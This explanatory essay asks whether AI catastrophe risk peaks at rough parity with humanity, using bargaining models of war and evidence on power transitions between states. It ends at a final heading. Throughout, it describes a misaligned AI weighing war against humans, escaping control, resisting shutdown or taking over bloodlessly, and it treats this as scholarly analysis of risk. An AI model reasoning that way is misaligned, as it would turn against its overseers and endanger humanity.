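# Is the riskiest period when AI capability roughly matches humanity's own?

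## The claim and the bargaining model used to test it

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies outcomes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One question is how the danger changes as AI systems grow more capable, as measured by what they can do on tasks. Some writers argue that the danger of catastrophic conflict is greatest when AI is roughly a match for humanity, because people can control weak AI and overwhelmingly strong AI has no need to fight. This differs from the natural expectation that the danger keeps rising with capability, since a system that can do more can also do more harm.

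The view applies to AI systems that pursue goals humans do not share, which researchers call misaligned. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers estimated about a 19 percent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. That figure is a single total for all future systems, while the view about the middle range concerns how risk changes with capability. It implies that the risk curve, which plots the chance of catastrophe against AI capability, has a hump.

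### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein state the idea most clearly, in the same law review article. They sort AI systems into three groups by power. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, even when the two sides' interests conflict sharply. Such a system gains nothing by attacking, because the attack would probably fail. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at once. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity if they chose to. They might need nothing from humans and run no risk in attacking them.

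Moderate-power systems have capabilities that are "roughly human level", with large error bars in both directions. Such a system has a reason to consider a fight, because it has some chance of escaping human control, but also a reason to hesitate, because it could lose. It could do great damage in the process, since humans are already capable of cyberattacks, drone attacks and attacks with biological weapons.

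*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) draws nearly the same limits. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human capabilities. In the preprint, Goldstein explains why the analysis excludes systems much weaker or much stronger than humans. Much weaker systems might have conflicting goals but would pose little risk. He compares humanity facing much stronger systems to ants. A person who steps on an ant-hill does not weigh the costs of a war with the ants, because those costs shrink towards nothing as one side's advantage grows. The analysis therefore covers the wide "middle" of the range, where each side has to think about what the other will do.

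These boundaries mark where strategy matters and do not measure a peak in risk. Salib and Goldstein want to know where law can change the outcome. They argue that humans and moderate-power AI would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and that legal rights for AI could get both out of it. They set aside the other two tranches because rights would make no difference there. With high-power systems, "We are dead either way", and with low-power systems there is "little risk to reduce".

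Taken as estimates of danger, those remarks describe a curve that starts low, climbs, and stays high, with no peak in the middle. The ant-hill comparison suggests the same pattern, since the ants die even though nobody would call the event a war.

One passage in the article comes closer to predicting a peak in danger. Salib and Goldstein hope for an exit from an "initial period of volatile and dangerous human-AI relations". That exit depends on humans and AIs both becoming so powerful that serious conflict is too destructive to contemplate, as it may be between superpowers. Danger falls in that scenario because humanity keeps pace, so the passage doesn't imply that danger would also fall if AI pulled far ahead.

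A further complication is that the sorting defines the low and high tranches by who would win a fight, but the middle one by what the AI can do. Power, in the sense that matters for war, is one side's chance of winning if the two sides fight, and parity is rough equality of power, with that chance near one half. A system that matched skilled humans at every task might still have very little power if it ran on a few machines that its owner could unplug. But Salib and Goldstein point out that even an AI less intelligent than a human can copy itself instantly and work around the clock. Parity could therefore arrive well before or well after AI reaches human-level capability, and evidence that risk peaks at one of these points is not automatically evidence that it peaks at the other.

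### What "riskiest" can mean

The claim may be true on one reading of "riskiest" and false on another.

On one reading, the riskiest level of AI capability is the one at which war between AI and humanity is most likely. Goldstein counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for some goal as war. An AI that took control without meeting resistance would not have fought a war in this sense. The chance of war could therefore fall almost to zero at the highest levels of capability even if humanity's prospects there were terrible.

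Expected harm differs from the chance of war. It is the chance of each bad outcome, including a bloodless takeover, multiplied by how bad that outcome is, then added up. For illustration, if AI at parity brings a 30 percent chance of a war in which humanity loses on average half of everything it values, the expected loss is 15 percent. If much stronger AI brings no chance of war but a 20 percent chance of a takeover in which humanity loses everything, the expected loss is 20 percent. In this example, war is most likely at parity, but expected harm is higher when AI is much stronger.

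People may also be asking which years should worry them most. The answer depends on how dangerous each level of capability is and how long AI stays there. The useful measure here is the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 2 percent a year for ten years adds up to about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, while a hazard of 10 percent a year for one year gives only 10 percent. A long period at a moderately dangerous level can therefore carry more total risk than a short period at a very dangerous one, even though each year of it is safer.

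The usual argument that risk peaks when AI capability roughly matches humanity's is mainly about fighting, so its reasoning can be checked against the large body of work on why states go to war.

### The bargaining model of war

The standard tool in that work is the bargaining model of war, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave it its best-known form. War is costly, and both sides know this beforehand, so they could in principle agree on something similar to the result fighting would produce and save themselves the cost. The puzzle is why they don't. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this question changed the field. Scholars used to explain a war by what the attacker hoped to gain, and they now also have to explain why the two sides could not settle.

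Fearon illustrates the point with $100. Two players can split the money in any way they both accept, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, less the $20 cost). Any split that gives each player more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than a fight would.

The same logic applies to AI and humanity. The notation here comes from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), and Goldstein also uses it. In the model, everything both sides want, such as computing power, energy and a say over what AI systems may do, is a pot worth 1. The AI side's present share is q. If the two sides fight, the AI side wins with probability p. War destroys a share d of the pot, the winner takes the remaining 1 − d, and the loser gets nothing.

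On average, then, the AI side can expect p(1 − d) from a war, and humanity can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Now consider a deal that gives the AI side a share x and leaves humanity with 1 − x. The AI side prefers the deal to war if x is greater than p(1 − d). Humanity prefers it if 1 − x is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the same as saying that x is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer the deal to war when x lies between these limits:

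p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

This is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. The upper limit multiplies out to p(1 − d) + d, so the range is d wide, which is the share that war would destroy. In Fearon's version, each side has its own cost of fighting, and the width is the sum of the two costs.

(The preprint by Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is humanity's expected payoff from war, and one has to subtract it from 1 to turn it into a limit on the AI side's share. The slip matters for the present question. With p at 0.5, the uncorrected formula puts both limits at the same point, and parity appears to leave no room for peace at all.)

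### Parity in the basic model

Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the pot, so d is 0.2. At parity, p is 0.5, and each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI side between 0.40 and 0.60 is better for both than fighting. Salib and Goldstein use the same numbers to show why there is room for compromise. The table adds two cases in which power is lopsided.

| AI side's chance of winning (p) | AI side's expected payoff from war | Humanity's expected payoff from war | AI shares that both prefer to war | Width |
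|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.20 |

As p rises, the range moves up and the AI side can demand more. The range does not narrow at parity or anywhere else.

If the AI side holds very little today, with q at 0.05 and p at 0.5, it would rather fight than keep its current share, because it can expect 0.40 from war. War still does not follow, because humanity can offer slightly more than 0.40 and keep almost 0.60, whereas a war would leave it with 0.40 on average. Powell shows that this holds however large the necessary concession is, as long as fighting is costly and each side knows what the other can expect from it. With p at 0.9, humanity would have to let the AI side have 0.72 of the pot. It would keep only 0.28, but that is more than the 0.08 it could expect from war.

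So parity alone does not cause war in the basic model. As Lake and Wan summarize it, power affects which side does better out of a settlement but not the likelihood of war. But Powell (1996) contrasts Fearon's finding that the distribution of power has no effect on the likelihood of war with a model by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, in which war is least likely when power is uneven. The second result fits the idea of a peak at parity much better. Theory alone therefore does not rule the idea out, but anyone who defends it has to say which departure from the basic model produces the peak.

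The model could instead let d change with p. The table holds the cost of war fixed, but both papers on AI and war suggest that an overwhelmingly strong AI could attack at trivial cost. If the total cost of war fell as AI grew stronger, the range would narrow at the top of the scale rather than at parity, so this change would not produce a peak in risk at parity.

Other departures concern the assumptions behind the range itself. Fearon lists three: there is some true probability that each side would win, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide whatever is at stake. The last looks doubtful for some disputes between humans and AI. Both might want sole control of a particular data centre, for example, and refuse to share it. Powell argues that even this does not explain a war. At parity, the two sides could toss a coin for the data centre. Each would have the same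 50 percent chance of getting it as in a war, but without the destruction, so each could expect 0.50 instead of the 0.40 it would expect from fighting. The remaining problem is trust, because nothing forces the loser of the toss to hand over the data centre.

That leaves two main explanations for war between rational opponents. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff to get better terms, so talking may not resolve the disagreement. If both sides are confident enough of winning, no division will satisfy them both. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large and rapid shifts in power.

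Neither explanation has an obvious connection to parity. Private information matters when the two sides' estimates of p are far apart, which can happen whether the true value is 0.2 or 0.5. Commitment problems depend on how much p is about to change, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 is as large as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The claim that risk peaks at parity therefore needs a further reason why disagreement or distrust would be worst when the sides are evenly matched.

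### "Humanity" and "AI" as two players

Everything so far treats humanity as one player and AI as another. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this is a simplification but suggest it may be accurate for the AI side. If millions of copies of one system share the same goals and can coordinate, they act in effect as a single decision-maker. The first AGI might also crowd out investment in rivals. Goldstein is less committed to any one picture. He allows that the AI side might be a single agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union of different systems under some form of government, and that the conflict might look more like a civil war or a guerrilla campaign than a war between states. He thinks the structure of the game matters more than how each side is organized.

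The simplification is harder to defend on the human side. Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, because he sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while other people bear the losses. Salib and Goldstein describe such a situation. A company that shuts down a misaligned system keeps the benefits, but the risk of retaliation falls on anyone the AI expects to side with the company, which could mean everyone. The people who make the decision may therefore bear only a small part of d, which would give them little reason to make concessions for peace. Powell also describes wars that result from shifts in power between factions inside a country and that would not have happened if each country had been a single actor.

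AI systems may also end up on opposite sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that AI agents which serve their users faithfully will reproduce some of the existing competition among those users, and that handing decisions to such agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. The opposing sides would then be coalitions of people and machines. Two of these coalitions could be at parity and go to war even though p would have no meaningful value for AI against humanity as a whole.

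## Do wars between states cluster at parity?

The basic bargaining model gives no reason to expect more wars at parity, but it leaves out a great deal. Real wars offer a separate check. For decades, political scientists have compared lists of wars since 1816 with estimates of each country's strength to see whether evenly matched states fight more often than others.

Two theories disagree about whether equality between states keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theory holds that it does, because each side can hold the other in check. Without a world government, nobody else will reliably protect a state from its neighbours, so it has to protect itself, and a state far stronger than the rest can impose its will on them. In the online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, Williams concludes from this theory that a state should keep up with its peers and stop any other country from pulling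 far ahead.

Power transition theory holds that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski introduced it in *World Politics* (1958). According to the theory, a dominant state builds an international order that suits itself. Weak states that dislike the order have to put up with it, but one that has grown nearly as strong as the dominant state can try to overturn it. Researchers who use the theory often treat a challenger as at parity once it has 80 percent of the dominant state's capabilities. The theory implies that a dominant state should stay well ahead, or else make concessions to rising powers as they grow.

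Power transition theory closely resembles the claim that an AI system once too weak to fight becomes dangerous as it approaches parity with humanity. The claim gains some support if wars between states cluster at parity, and loses its most obvious historical parallel if they don't.

### Equality, overtaking and rapid change

Arguments about parity often conflate equality, overtaking and rapid change in the balance of power, which do not always occur together. Suppose two states hold all the power between them. If each holds about half for fifty years, they are equal, but neither overtakes the other. If one state's share rises from 40 to 60 percent in twenty years, it overtakes the other, and the two are equal only briefly. If its share rises from 10 to 30 percent in twenty years, the balance changes just as fast, but the two are never close to equal.

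An AI that went from very weak to much stronger than humanity would equal humanity and then overtake it, and its power might also change quickly for much of that time. How the risk changes over time depends on which of these causes wars. If equality does, risk peaks at parity and stays high for as long as parity lasts. If overtaking does, risk also peaks at parity, but a long period of parity would be fairly safe. If rapid change does, risk is highest when power shifts fastest, which could be well before or well after parity.

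### Overtaking among the great powers

The best-known early test is *The War Ledger*, by Organski and Jacek Kugler (1980). Among "contenders", the few states strong enough to compete for first place, they found war only where one was overtaking another. About half of those overtakings led to war. They found no significant link among major powers as a whole.

Houweling and Siccama (1988), in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, had serious objections to how Organski and Kugler ran their test. They repeated it with different data and a procedure they considered more appropriate, and found a statistically significant link between power transitions and war, both among the three or four strongest states and among all major powers.

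In *Escalation to world war*, Houweling and Siccama (1992) give the figures behind this result. They divided the years from 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, most of them about twenty years long, so that the dates of wars would not influence the boundaries between periods. They paired every major power with every other in each period, which gave 119 pairs. They then sorted the pairs by relative power, treating two states as equal if their capabilities differed by no more than 20 percent, and checked which pairs had gone to war.

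| Relative power during the period | All major powers: pairs at war | Share at war | Three or four strongest states: pairs at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 | 23% | 2 of 12 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 4 of 18 | 22% | 1 of 7 |
| One state overtook the other | 12 of 26 | 46% | 8 of 17 |
| All pairs | 33 of 119 | 28% | 11 of 36 |

Rough equality alone made no difference to whether two states fought. When Houweling and Siccama narrowed the definition of equality to a gap of 10 percent, only one of ten equal pairs fought. At 5 percent, only two pairs remained, and neither fought. These samples are tiny, but if anything they suggest that states that stay roughly equal are peaceful.

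Pairs in which one state overtook the other went to war about twice as often as the rest. Grouping these pairs with the roughly equal ones gives war in 16 of 44 cases, or 36 percent, but all of the extra risk in that group comes from the overtakings. A researcher who saw only the combined figure might wrongly conclude that equality is dangerous.

Even so, slightly more than half of the pairs in which one state overtook the other stayed at peace. A 46 percent chance of war over twenty years averages about 3 percent a year, compared with about 1.3 percent for unequal pairs. Unequal pairs are so common that they make up 17 of the 33 pairs at war. Many great-power wars therefore had nothing to do with parity.

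### How firm is the overtaking result?

The result rests on fewer events than one would think from the table. Twelve of the 26 pairs with an overtaking went to war, whereas about six would have done so at the rate for unequal pairs. The finding therefore depends on about six extra cases, which are not independent because one world war puts several pairs of states at war at once. Houweling and Siccama also list the leading states that fought another leading power in a period when they were going through a power transition. The 14 entries come from only five periods and correspond in effect to the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War.

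Some of the coding is also open to dispute. When a state joins the list of major powers with a higher score than an existing member, Houweling and Siccama count it as having overtaken that member. Their examples are the United States in 1900 and China in 1950. China also entered the Korean War in 1950, so an overtaking and a war appear in the same period, although the overtaking was recorded because China joined the list, not because of a burst of growth.

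Six entries for leading states show a power transition without a war, and Houweling and Siccama explain each one. Two of the states were allies in the Holy Alliance. Nuclear weapons, they argue, deterred the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975. The sixth state, Russia, had just finished one war and then faced unrest at home. These explanations are plausible, but a theory is hard to refute when its defenders can add so many after the fact. The nuclear explanation also contradicts Organski and Kugler, who thought that nuclear weapons did nothing to deter war. If Houweling and Siccama are right about nuclear deterrence, their view fits Salib and Goldstein's hope for a peace with AI like the one between the superpowers.

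A more damaging objection is that the war may have come before the overtaking. The design puts the two together if they fall in the same period of about twenty years, so a war that ruined one state and let another pass it could count as support for the theory. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, find that power transitions are more often the results of wars than their causes, that transitions are very rare, and that most have been peaceful. They also find that when rising and dominant powers do fight, neither side is mainly trying to defend or revise the international order, the motive that power transition theory gives them.

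Houweling and Siccama found overtakings in more than a fifth of their pairs, which is hard to reconcile with "very rare". The likely reason is that they count any major power passing any other, while Lebow and Valentino are testing a theory about challengers to a dominant state and doubt that any state has ever dominated for long. Timing is a problem under either definition. Houweling and Siccama call their own design rather primitive in this respect and acknowledge that states may fight before an expected overtaking or long after one. A war fought before an expected overtaking would still fit some versions of the theory, but not if the war itself caused the overtaking.

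### Dissatisfied challengers

Defenders of power transition theory can reply that it never predicted war at every overtaking, because the challenger also has to be dissatisfied. In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, Lemke and Werner (1996) tested this version by treating an unusually rapid military build-up by the challenger as a sign of commitment to changing the existing order. They found that parity and this commitment both made war more likely.

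A rapid military build-up is a weak measure of a state's dissatisfaction with the existing order. The state may be arming because it resents that order, but it may also be arming because it expects to be attacked. In the second case, the build-up is a response to approaching war and is little evidence of dissatisfaction.

There is also a theoretical difficulty, which Kim and Morrow raise in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). If other states can see that a state is rising, it can demand more at each step and they have reason to give way, so grievances should not build up into a major war. Kim and Morrow do find in their model that a rising state is generally more willing to fight if it gets little from the existing arrangement and expects war to do it little damage. That makes the match between a state's power and its benefits more important than parity itself.

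### The Thucydides count

The best-known figure comes from the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015), a Harvard project that supplied the cases for a book by the political scientist Graham Allison. The project found sixteen cases in the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve of them, or 75 percent, ended in war. The project is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta.

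That percentage cannot show that rising powers make war more likely without a comparison group, because great powers in early modern Europe often fought one another. The comparison requires the share of great-power pairs that went to war over similar periods when neither threatened to displace the other. Houweling and Siccama's table has such a group for a later period, the unequal pairs, which fought 23 percent of the time.

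The cases are also long. The Habsburg-Ottoman case covers wars between 1526 and 1699, and the case of France and the Habsburgs covers forty years of intermittent fighting. The longer a rivalry lasts, the more chances it has to include a war, so a high share of cases with war can reflect a low annual risk. If a typical case lasted fifty years, a 75 percent chance of at least one war would come to a little under 3 percent a year.

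Few of the early cases show two sides at parity when war began. The case file describes the Holy Roman emperor Ferdinand II as the most powerful ruler in Central Europe at his election in 1619. Sweden, which attacked in 1630, was a fast-rising power with an army of 45,000. England fought the Dutch Republic several times between 1652 and 1674, and Dutch dominance survived those wars. Allison set out to study wars like these, between a leading state and a growing one, but they provide little evidence about what happens when p is near one half.

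The peaceful cases are useful for the case file's explanations of how the two sides avoided war. Portugal and Spain came close to fighting over new lands in the Americas in the 1490s. Both remembered an earlier five-year war that had ended in a near stalemate, and neither could easily afford another. The pope, an outside authority, could threaten either king with excommunication, and his proposed dividing line became the starting point for the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. In the bargaining model's terms, the expected cost of war was high and a third party helped make a deal hold.

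The project describes its list as open to revision and has published further candidate cases, along with replies to its critics. More cases would help with the small sample, but they would not provide a comparison group unless the project also collected pairs of states in which neither was rising.

### Rapid change without equality

Kim and Morrow argue that parity has no special importance and that overtaking is just one kind of power shift. They expect a rising state to demand more whenever its prospects in a war improve, whether the change brings it to 70, 100 or 130 percent of the declining state's capabilities.

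Houweling and Siccama's figures cannot rule this out. Every pair of states with a real overtaking went through a shift in relative power, whereas the unequal group mixes pairs that shifted a great deal with pairs that barely shifted. Separating the two explanations would require comparing overtakings with equally large shifts that stopped short of equality. If both kinds of pair fought at the same rate, the doubling in the table would come from the rapid change in relative power that accompanied overtaking, not from parity itself.

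Charles Doran and Wes Parsons studied change more directly, by tracking how each great power's share of total capabilities rose and fell. According to the P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, their 1980 analysis covered 77 cases in which a major power started a war, and wars that began during "critical periods" in a state's rise or decline were more likely to become extensive. The most dangerous moments were inflection points, where the rate of growth or decline changed fairly suddenly, not the peaks and troughs. The same summary describes these results as doubtful because some steps in the method look ad hoc.

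Houweling and Siccama report a later analysis by Doran that covers 36 observations of the leading powers. War occurred in 11 of the 20 observations that included a critical point and in none of the 16 that did not. This looks like a stronger pattern than the one for overtaking, but peaks, troughs and inflection points all count as critical points, so more than half of the observations contain one. Houweling and Siccama also took their capability figures from Doran and Parsons, so a flaw in those figures could affect both sets of results.

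An inflection point is also a change in trend, so a state can grow fast and steadily for decades without reaching one. Doran's results suggest that wars follow when a state's path departs from what everyone had come to expect. That could be important for AI, where progress may speed up or stall without much warning, but it gives no reason to single out parity.

### All pairs of states

Great powers are few, so other researchers have studied much larger sets of countries. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined every pair of states from 1816 to 1965 and seven conditions that might make a pair more likely to go to war. Taken one at a time, most of the conditions, including roughly equal power, were associated with war as expected. When Bremer considered them together, the most important was a shared or nearby border. Next, in order, were the absence of an alliance, of a more advanced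 economy, of a democratic government and of an overwhelming advantage in power. The presence of a major power came last.

Power therefore ranked fifth of six. Bremer found that pairs with a huge gap in strength are safer than other pairs, but this does not imply that an exactly equal pair is more dangerous than one in which one side is, say, twice as strong. Applied to AI, the finding supports one part of the claim, that weak systems will not fight, but leaves open whether the chance of war peaks at parity or is much the same across a wide middle range.

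Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, gives a reason to doubt that parity itself causes conflict. States tend to enter the international system in geographic clusters, and neighbours then develop under similar conditions. They end up with similar capabilities, and the gaps between them change little over time. If new neighbours also have more to quarrel about, such as unsettled borders, equal pairs would fight more often than unequal ones without equality being the cause.

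To test this, Gibler used several indicators of the conditions under which states had entered the system. Each one alone eliminated the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no relationship between parity and the wars of that period. His acknowledgements credit a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with pointing out that most wars are between unequal states and coalitions. That alone would not refute a parity effect, because far more pairs of states are unequal than equal. But the effect disappeared under several controls, which is serious evidence against it.

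Gibler's argument is a weaker objection to the overtaking result. It explains why neighbours that are always about equal might fight, and it depends on gaps in capability staying nearly constant. Organski and Kugler's theory is about the few great powers whose relative capabilities changed a lot.

Recent data have not settled the matter. Williams uses a 2024 dataset of militarized confrontations, most of them well short of war, to analyse pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. He controls for shared borders, distance, major-power status and years since the last confrontation. In his first model, he estimates the chance that one country will start a confrontation with another, and finds that countries are more likely to do so when they are stronger than their opponent. He takes this as support for balance-of-power theory. In his second, he estimates the chance that a confrontation will begin,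 regardless of who starts it, and finds that unequal pairs have fewer confrontations, which favours power transition theory. Williams says he doesn't know why the results conflict, and warns that small choices in research design can produce evidence for either side.

Both results can be true. The stronger country in an unequal pair may start most of the fights even if unequal pairs fight less often overall. The first model cannot show a peak at parity, because it assumes that a country's willingness to start a fight goes steadily up or steadily down as its advantage grows. Any increase for the stronger side therefore comes with a decrease for the weaker one.

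Williams's published estimates also show that the effect is small. In his first model, two equally strong neighbours each have about a 0.45 percent chance of starting a confrontation in the next year, if neither is a major power, their capitals are 500 kilometres apart and they have been at peace for twenty years. If one is ten times as strong as the other, its chance is about 0.55 percent and the weaker country's is about 0.37 percent, so the total is roughly 0.9 percent either way. A tenfold advantage multiplies the odds that a country will start a confrontation by about 1.2, while a shared border multiplies them by about 23. In the second model, the relevant one for parity, Williams again finds that the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the chance of a confrontation.

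### What the capability indexes measure

Most of these studies assume that researchers can tell when two states are equal. The standard measure, the Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC), averages a country's share of the world total in six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. Researchers compare two countries by dividing one score by the other.

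A ratio near one means that two states have similar amounts of these resources, but it does not mean that each has an even chance of winning, which is what parity means in the bargaining model. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes. They used machine learning on the same data to build a score that estimates how a dispute between two particular countries would turn out. This score predicts outcomes far better than the ratio does.

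It is unclear how much this weakens the earlier findings. Williams has compared many of the available measures and says they are strongly correlated and that the choice between them will rarely change a result much. But when Carroll and Kenkel repeated a well-known study of power and benefits with their own score, its main conclusion changed. They also reran 18 other analyses that included power as a control variable, and their score usually improved the fit.

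Random measurement errors tend to make a real pattern look weaker, so parity might matter more than the weak results suggest. Systematic errors could create a pattern where none exists, for example if the index regularly overrates large, poor countries that happen to have hostile neighbours.

Alliances also make it harder to tell when one state has overtaken another. Kim and Morrow found that a state's capabilities have to include the support it can expect from allies. A declining state often looks for allies, so a rival that has passed it in steel production and troop numbers may still be the weaker side in a war. The rival may then not overtake it until years after the date in the data, if at all.

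### From states to AI

There is little historical evidence that equal strength by itself causes war between states. The chance of war between two great powers may roughly double in a period when one overtakes the other, but that estimate depends on a handful of wars, and the fighting itself may have caused some of the overtakings. There is better evidence that two states fight less when one is overwhelmingly stronger, although Gibler's results cast doubt on even that. Applying any of these findings to AI requires further assumptions.

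Houweling and Siccama's figures are for periods of about twenty years, and an AI might pass humanity much faster than that. If it took one year, and the danger built up with each year of the overtaking, the rate for great powers would imply about a 3 percent chance of war. If the danger came from the overtaking itself, however long it took, the same data would imply 46 percent. Neither number is a forecast, but the estimate depends heavily on which assumption is right, and the data on states cannot show that.

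The statistics also count only wars, so when a weak state gives in to a strong one without a fight, it counts as peace, as a bloodless AI takeover would. A low rate of war between very unequal states therefore doesn't show that the weaker ones fare well.

An AI system has no population or steel output to enter into an index, and its scores on tasks may be a poor guide to p for the reasons already given. Humans and AI also lack the kind of shared history that makes neighbouring states alike. If Gibler is right that this history explains why equal states have more disputes, the pattern gives no reason to expect more disputes between humans and an equally capable AI. It is less clear how the effect of borders applies to AI. Borders matter partly because they give states things to fight over and make it easy for them to reach each other, and an AI that runs on human computers and depends on human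 power stations is about as close to its rival as it could be.

An AI's motives for conflict may also differ from a state's. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow analysed wars since 1648 and concluded that rising, great and dominant powers go to war far more often for standing than for security or material gain. If he is right, part of the danger of a power transition may come from the pride of rulers and nations. An AI with no interest in status might lack that pride, though training on human writing could give it something similar.

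The data are mostly about how wars start, while the concern with AI is catastrophe. Kim and Morrow point out that no state begins a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their account, the great wars began as smaller ones and grew when other powers joined. Houweling and Siccama add that fights between two states spread when power is widely dispersed and no one is strong enough to stop them. Britain's share of great-power capabilities was lower in 1914 and in 1939 than at any earlier time since 1816. A war between AI and all of humanity would have no outside powers to join or stop it, so its size would depend on what the two sides could do to each other.

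## Uncertainty over who would win

Equal strength by itself does not seem to make states fight, but it could contribute to mutual optimism, one of the main causes of war in the bargaining model. Two closely matched sides may each expect to do well in a war, in which case neither will accept what the other is willing to offer. This is less likely when one side is obviously stronger, because both can see how a fight would end. Mutual optimism is the strongest reason to expect the risk of war between AI and humanity to peak near parity.

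The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the idea famous in *The Causes of War* (1973). In a sentence Fearon quotes, he wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Fearon's $100 game shows why. If both players are sure of winning, one must be wrong, but each still values the fight at $80. No split of $100 gives both players $80, so they fight.

### How much disagreement it takes

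The two sides do not have to be sure of winning for this to happen. Call the AI side's estimate of its own chance pA, and humanity's estimate of that same chance pH. The AI side will accept no less than pA(1 − d). Humanity will concede no more than pH(1 − d) + d. No deal satisfies both if the first amount is larger than the second:

pA(1 − d) > pH(1 − d) + d

Moving the pH term to the left and dividing by 1 − d gives the condition for war:

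pA − pH > d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, no split is acceptable to both sides when the AI side rates its chance of winning more than 0.25 higher than humanity does. Suppose the AI side puts its chance at 0.60 and humanity puts it at 0.40. The AI side wants at least 0.48 of the pot and humanity will give up to 0.52, so they can still settle. If the estimates are 0.65 and 0.35, the AI side wants at least 0.52 and humanity will give no more than 0.48, so they can't. If the AI side is more pessimistic about its chances than humanity is, the bargaining range is wider than it would be if they agreed.

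The two sides' estimates cannot differ by more than 0.25 if both put p above 0.75 or both put it below 0.25, because each of those ranges is only 0.25 wide. This ties the mechanism to parity, but only loosely. Estimates of 0.30 and 0.02 are far enough apart for war, even though both sides agree that the AI would probably lose. When the gap is large enough for war, the average of the two estimates can lie anywhere between 0.125 and 0.875.

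The more destructive the war would be, the more the two sides' estimates of p must differ to rule out a deal. If war would destroy 5 percent of the pot, a gap slightly above 0.05 is enough. If it would destroy a third, the gap must exceed 0.5. If it would destroy half or more, no disagreement about p can rule out a deal, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Fearon gives a historical case in which the two sides' estimates differed widely. Before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, which Japan won, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty. If "almost certain" means 95 percent, the two sides' estimates of Russia's chances differed by 45 percentage points. Japan's estimate was hardly optimistic, but it was far too high for Japan to accept any deal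 that Russia would have thought fair.

### If war gets cheaper as one side pulls ahead

The same error also produces a larger gap between the two sides' estimates of p when they are near parity. Suppose each side overrates its own odds of winning by a factor of three. If the true odds are even, the AI side puts p at 0.75 and humanity puts it at 0.25, a gap of 0.5. If the true odds are nine to one in the AI side's favour, the estimates are 0.96 and 0.75, and the gap shrinks to 0.21. With d at 0.2, these errors make war possible when the true value of p is between about 0.12 and 0.88, and the gap is widest when the true value is 0.5.

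That is a real peak at parity, but it assumes that war causes the same losses whatever the balance of power. Goldstein expects those losses to shrink as the two sides' power diverges. The last column of the table shows the results if d is 0.2 at parity, 0.07 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 0.008 when it has a 99 percent chance.

| True p | AI side's estimate | Humanity's estimate | Gap | Gap needed for war, d fixed at 0.2 | Gap needed for war, d shrinking |
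|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

War is possible only in the middle row if d is fixed, but in every row if d shrinks. The two sides disagree less at the extremes, but they also have less to lose by fighting, so a smaller disagreement is enough for war. The disagreement is twice what is needed at parity and more than three times what is needed at 0.99. If d fell more slowly, to 0.05 at the top of the scale, the disagreement there would be too small for war and the peak would return. Whether mutual optimism produces a peak therefore depends on whether the disagreement or the cost of war falls faster as one side pulls ahead, and nobody has measured either for AI.

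The fights at the two ends of the table would be very different from the one in the middle. When p is 0.01, the fight might be an AI trying to escape and its owner shutting it down. When p is 0.99, humanity would probably lose quickly.

### What the data on states show

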